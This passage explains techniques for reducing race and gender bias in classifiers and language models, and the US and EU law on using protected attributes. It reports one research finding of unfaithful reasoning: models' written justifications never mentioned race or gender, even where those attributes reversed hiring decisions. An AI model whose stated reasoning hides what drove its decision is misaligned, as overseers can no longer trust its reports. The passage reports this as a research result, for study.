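Garg and colleagues compared ways to reduce this gap. One, which they call blindness, replaces every identity term on a list with the same placeholder. Another leaves the words in place but adds a penalty during training whenever swapping one identity term for another changes the score. They kept some terms off the list to see whether each method also worked for those.

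| Model | Gap, listed terms | Gap, unlisted terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | "Some people are Christian" (unlisted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 98% | 2% | 4% |
| Placeholder | 0 | 0.090 | 61% | 61% | 16% |
| Strongest penalty | 0.002 | 0.076 | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The placeholder guarantees a perfect result for listed terms but barely helps with unlisted ones. It also gives the first two sentences the same score by rating both as probably toxic. The penalty gives more sensible scores. Neither remedy noticeably reduced the model's overall AUC.

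Two sentences that differ only in the identity term should not always get the same toxicity score. "That's so gay" is a common insult, for example, whereas "That's so straight" is not. The penalised model missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had caught, and in 27 of them the toxicity depended on which identity term was used. Some swaps also require changing other words. If "Christians" becomes "Jews" in "Christians go to church", then "church" should become "synagogue". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to texts with several identity terms.

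Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their test is narrower than counterfactual fairness. It may be enough for comments about a group, where the concern is how the model reacts to the word itself. On CVs, a swap test, like the résumé experiments, misses any disadvantage already reflected in the rest of the document, such as the lack of an unpaid internship that the applicant could not afford to take.

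### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

The simplest way to try to make a language model blind to race and gender is to tell it to ignore them. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 65 scenarios about whether to approve a loan, award a scholarship or grant some other benefit. They wrote each scenario for two genders and four racial groups, making 520 versions. They also wrote a version of each that left out race and gender and used "they", which showed how the model would answer if it really were blind.

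A language model gives each possible next word a score called a logit. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Leaving other words aside, a difference of 0 means a 50% chance of "yes", 1 means 73% and 3 means 95%. Christian and Mazor measured how far this difference moved, on average, from its value in the blind version. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

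| Instruction | GPT-4.1, distance from blind answer | Qwen2.5-7B, distance from blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. A shift of 3.85 logits can raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%, or a 99.3% chance to 99.99%, so the table does not show how many decisions changed.

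The instructions reduced the average differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people after each of the first three. With the redacted version, neither model showed a significant difference between groups, yet individual answers were further from the blind answers than with no instruction. An auditor who compared only group averages would have missed this. Part of the extra distance came from a general shift in the answers. For example, both models became more likely to say "yes" overall when told to ignore race and gender.

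Christian and Mazor then let each model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself, which could see only that prompt. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used this option 24% of the time and Qwen used it 30% of the time. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these prompts, but a third of the prompts included pronouns that revealed gender.

To test what correct redaction could achieve, the researchers supplied the blind copy's answer themselves, and both models usually adopted it. Their answers were then closer to the blind copy's than under any other condition, including no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

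Redaction was easy here because the scenarios stated race and gender in known places. Removing dialect or the name of a college that reveals someone's group would be much harder. A developer who can redact reliably could skip the first model and use the blind copy's answer. Consulting a copy makes more sense in a chat, where nobody edits the user's message first. Even then, the model may reject the copy's answer. In a separate test about disputes between the user and someone else, both models followed the copy's answer more often when it favored the user.

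Neither GPT-4.1 nor Qwen2.5-7B is among the newest models, and current ones may respond differently to the same instructions.

### Editing a hiring model from the inside

Instructions can also appear to work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real CVs with names that suggested different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With short prompts, the models interviewed the groups at nearly equal rates.

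The researchers then added an employer's name, location and description of its culture. With details about Meta, interview rates in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 6 to 9 percentage points between Black and white candidates. In Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Every bias that appeared favoured Black and female candidates. This is compatible with Hofmann and colleagues' finding that a model can respond well to an open mention of race and badly to a dialect associated with it.

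Asking the three commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the bias, but the bias returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs where changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

Removing names did not eliminate bias either. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous CVs to show that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A college can suggest more than race, but the bias shrank when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race.

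The edit works on activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it reads each piece of text:

1. Give the model invented texts about people from two groups, and average its activations for each group.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, as the direction u that represents group.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
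4. As the model reads a real CV, move every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along u. If the groups' average positions are 1 and 3, b is 2, and an activation at 3.5 moves back by 1.5. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer of the model.

The edit reduced differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two others. Like LEACE, the edit removes information only along particular directions, so a nonlinear trace of race or gender could remain.

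The method requires access to a model's internal workings. Karvonen and Marks could therefore edit only openly available models, and an employer who rents a commercial model usually cannot use the method. They also measured success by average interview rates, but Christian and Mazor's experiment showed that equal averages do not guarantee that each candidate gets the answer a blind model would give.

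*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce bias without trying to make the model blind to group. The model writes out its reasoning many times, a second model scores every step for bias, and the final decision is a vote that gives less weight to biased reasoning. In a job-screening test, this narrowed gender gaps by more than 20%. But the second model scores only the written reasoning, so it could miss cases like the 63 CVs, where the reasoning didn't mention race or gender.

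## Does the law allow developers to use the attribute these methods need?

A developer can build an unaware model without knowing anyone's race or sex, but needs that information for at least a sample of people to check whether the model treats groups equally. With adversarial de-biasing and counterfactual fairness, the developer needs it earlier, to build the model.

| Technique | Group data to build the model | Group data to score a new person |
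|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | No | No |
| Adversarial de-biasing | Yes | Only if the model uses group openly; otherwise it relies on proxies |
| Counterfactual fairness | Usually, to estimate what the attribute affects | Usually, to infer the person's background variables |

The methods also differ in how much data on the attribute they need. Beutel and colleagues found that an adversary trained on the gender of only 500 people could make predictions fairer, so a developer might get enough data from volunteers. A rule such as u − r needs every applicant's group. The exception is a predictor that uses only inputs the attribute does not affect, which requires causal knowledge but no data on anyone's group.

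### Two bans that pull in opposite directions

A ban on direct discrimination gives developers a reason not to collect attributes such as race, since a lender that never records race can hardly use it in a score. But without group data, a lender can't tell whether its rules disadvantage any group, or whether an equally accurate model would do less harm, so a ban on indirect discrimination gives it a reason to collect the data.

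In US employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act contains both bans. It covers neutral practices with unequal effects, and since 1991 it has also forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the example population, the adversarial and residual methods both set the cut-off at −1 for group 0 and 0 for group 1. If the groups were women and men, a US employer could not lawfully use that rule, however good the causal argument for it.

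Using the attribute only in training is harder to classify. The finished model gives the same score to two people with the same inputs, so on a narrow view it treats nobody differently. On a wider view, choosing a model because of its effect on groups is enough to count as different treatment. The Supreme Court ruled on a related question in Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), after the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. But the majority added that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. Adversarial training happens before anyone applies, so it looks more like designing a test than discarding the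 results.

The training's effect on the model probably matters too. Training that makes a model rely less on surname or birthplace is fairly easy to defend. With different data, the same algorithm can make a model reward long hair, as in the simulation by Lipton and colleagues, and that is much harder to defend.

### The US credit rule of 2026

Lending has its own law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. For almost fifty years, its implementing rule, Regulation B, recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a lender could break the law unintentionally if a neutral practice disproportionately hurt a protected group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. A lender with two equally accurate models therefore took a legal risk if it chose the one with a much larger gap in approval rates between groups.

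The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April as Federal Register document 2026-07804 and effective from 21 July. On the CFPB's reading of ECOA, the lender may now choose either model. A neutral input such as postcode violates ECOA only if it is a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic.

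An unaware model is therefore the safest choice under ECOA, even if it leaves large gaps. A score that subtracts r is not allowed, because Regulation B already barred every protected characteristic except age as a variable in a credit score, and the CFPB kept that restriction. It is unclear whether adversarial training is allowed. The finished score need not contain the attribute, but the wording on intentional proxies covers advantages as well as disadvantages, so a plaintiff could cite it against a lender whose training taught the model to favour traits common among women. The lender could answer that it was removing proxies, not creating them.

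Many lenders also lack the data because, outside mortgages and a few other exceptions, Regulation B bars them from asking applicants about race or sex. They may collect this information to test their own compliance, but may not consider it when they evaluate creditworthiness, and training the scoring model on it would at least come close to breaking that rule. The CFPB has also forbidden for-profit lenders to use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special credit programmes, which they had used to reach groups with poor access to loans.

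Sometimes the ban on using the attribute preserves a harm. Coots and colleagues corrected their model's overestimate of women's risk by adding gender, but lenders are not allowed to do that in their credit scores, and the old rule did not allow it either.

The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA lacks the phrase that the Supreme Court treated as a reference to effects in the Fair Housing Act, which forbids landlords and sellers to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report, which stated that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB replied that a committee report cannot outweigh the text of the statute. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them against the change.

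The CFPB also worries that fear of disparate-impact suits leads lenders to take race into account when they design their policies. Opponents objected that it had given no example of a lender doing so. Lipton and colleagues proved that the most accurate way to equalize selection rates is to set a separate cut-off for each group, so a lender under pressure to equalize outcomes does have a reason to use race. But Höltgen and Oliver narrowed gaps by leaving the attribute out, with almost no loss of accuracy. Lenders could also pass the effects test with unequal rates if they had a good reason for them.

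### Lawsuits, and the laws that remain

Two groups of plaintiffs have sued the CFPB over the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first case in Washington on 27 May 2026, with another advocacy group and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test for discrimination. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the CFPB may well win. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) is the announcement from the legal group that represents them.

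On 7 August, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces ECOA, gave up disparate-impact claims under every law. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that companies can reliably protect themselves from such claims only by balancing their outcomes by race. That goes too far if the business-need defence works, though the FTC contends that the defence often protects companies very little in practice. The FTC still intends to pursue intentional discrimination.

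An FTC proposal from July might apply to the techniques themselves. It would treat "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI output as deceptive, and Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* warns that this could cover models that correct for bias. Free Press campaigns against the policy, and its main example is a model's account of slavery rather than a credit score.

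Other federal laws still allow disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court accepted them for housing in 2015, so a mortgage lender can still face one, and Title VII still allows them against employers. But federal agencies have become much less likely to bring these cases. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* describes similar retreats by the housing and justice departments. In an opinion of 9 June, which the FTC cites, the Justice Department reasons that the federal government may not coerce employers into policies motivated by race. That leaves much of the enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states. Private plaintiffs can still argue that ECOA itself covers disparate impact, because courts need not accept the CFPB's interpretation.

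New York and Illinois have their own lending laws that cover disparate impact, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule. California has explicitly applied its employment discrimination law to automated decisions since October 2025, and an employer's bias testing can count as evidence there. The Mortgage Bankers Association has already sued over New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The lenders say the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026). A car lender and a mortgage lender using the same unaware model can now face quite different risks, and a single lender's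 risks can also differ between states.

### The European Union

EU law also restricts use of the attribute, even when it improves accuracy. A 2004 directive let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different prices if reliable statistics supported the difference. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged this exception, and in 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down, effective 21 December 2012. If the groups in the car insurance example were women and men, an EU insurer could not charge the accurate and counterfactually fair price, 100X − 200A, because the formula includes A.

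Features can be stronger or weaker proxies for a protected attribute. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ruling, car insurers may use engine size, although men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. They may not use a driver's height or weight.

Intention matters less in EU law than under the CFPB's rule. In 2015 the Court considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had hung its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. This was direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin. Otherwise, it could still be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. A bank whose model gives lower scores to people in a particular postcode could therefore be liable in the EU even if it didn't intend to discriminate.

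The General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids companies to process "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a developer needs only an ordinary legal basis to train an adversary on sex but needs an exception to train one on ethnicity.

The AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, process special-category data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. These conditions suit adversarial de-biasing, which can discard the group labels after training, but they fit counterfactual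 fairness badly, because a company that scores people by u − r needs to know everyone's group for as long as it uses the model.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this permission to companies that use AI systems, as well as those that build them, and to systems that are not high-risk. The proposal was part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which also proposed delaying the high-risk rules that had been due to apply from August 2026. Developers need to check which text is in force before relying on the wider permission.

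### Estimating groups that nobody recorded

When companies or auditors have no group records, they often estimate them. The usual American method for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their address:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and an area is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate of living in the area gives a ratio of 0.6 × 2 to 0.4 × 1, or 3 to 1, so someone with that surname in that area has an estimated 75% chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

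The FTC criticizes this method, citing a senator's letter that refers to "high error rates for racial minorities". Errors matter, but they can understate a disparity as well as exaggerate one. Suppose there are 200 Black and 800 white applicants, and half of the Black applicants live in mostly Black areas. The method labels that half correctly and everyone else as white. It would exaggerate the disparity at a lender that approves 50% of applicants from the mostly Black areas and 70% from elsewhere, whatever their race. It would understate the disparity at a lender that approves 60% of Black and 70% of white applicants in every area.

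| Lender | True approval rate, Black | True approval rate, white | True gap | Gap the auditor measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by area | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 20 points |
| Decides by race | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 9 points |

The auditor sees a gap twice as large at the lender that ignores race, because the method finds exactly the Black applicants the lender treats worst. Checking the estimates against people whose race is known would show how many labels are wrong. To correct the measured gap, the auditor would also need to know whether the lender treats the mislabelled people differently from the rest of their group.

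American lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still use such estimates to check their own compliance, but it declined to do so. Estimating the attribute does not avoid the restrictions in the EU either. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation is special-category data, and the same reasoning would cover ethnicity inferred from a surname.

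Estimated labels do more harm when a model uses them to score individuals. Suppose the records of the example population give the wrong group for a random 10% of applicants in each group. The recorded groups then have average test scores of 0.1 and 0.9, so an employer who applies the residual method subtracts only 0.8 points, sometimes from the wrong people. The true groups' adjusted scores still differ by an average of 0.36 points, more than a third of the original gap. Even an employer who knew the right deduction would treat mislabelled applicants too harshly or too leniently. With the bar at u − r = −1, a correctly labelled applicant from either group has a 76% chance of selection. The chance is 50% for someone from group 0 recorded in group 1, and 92% for someone from group 1 recorded in group 0.
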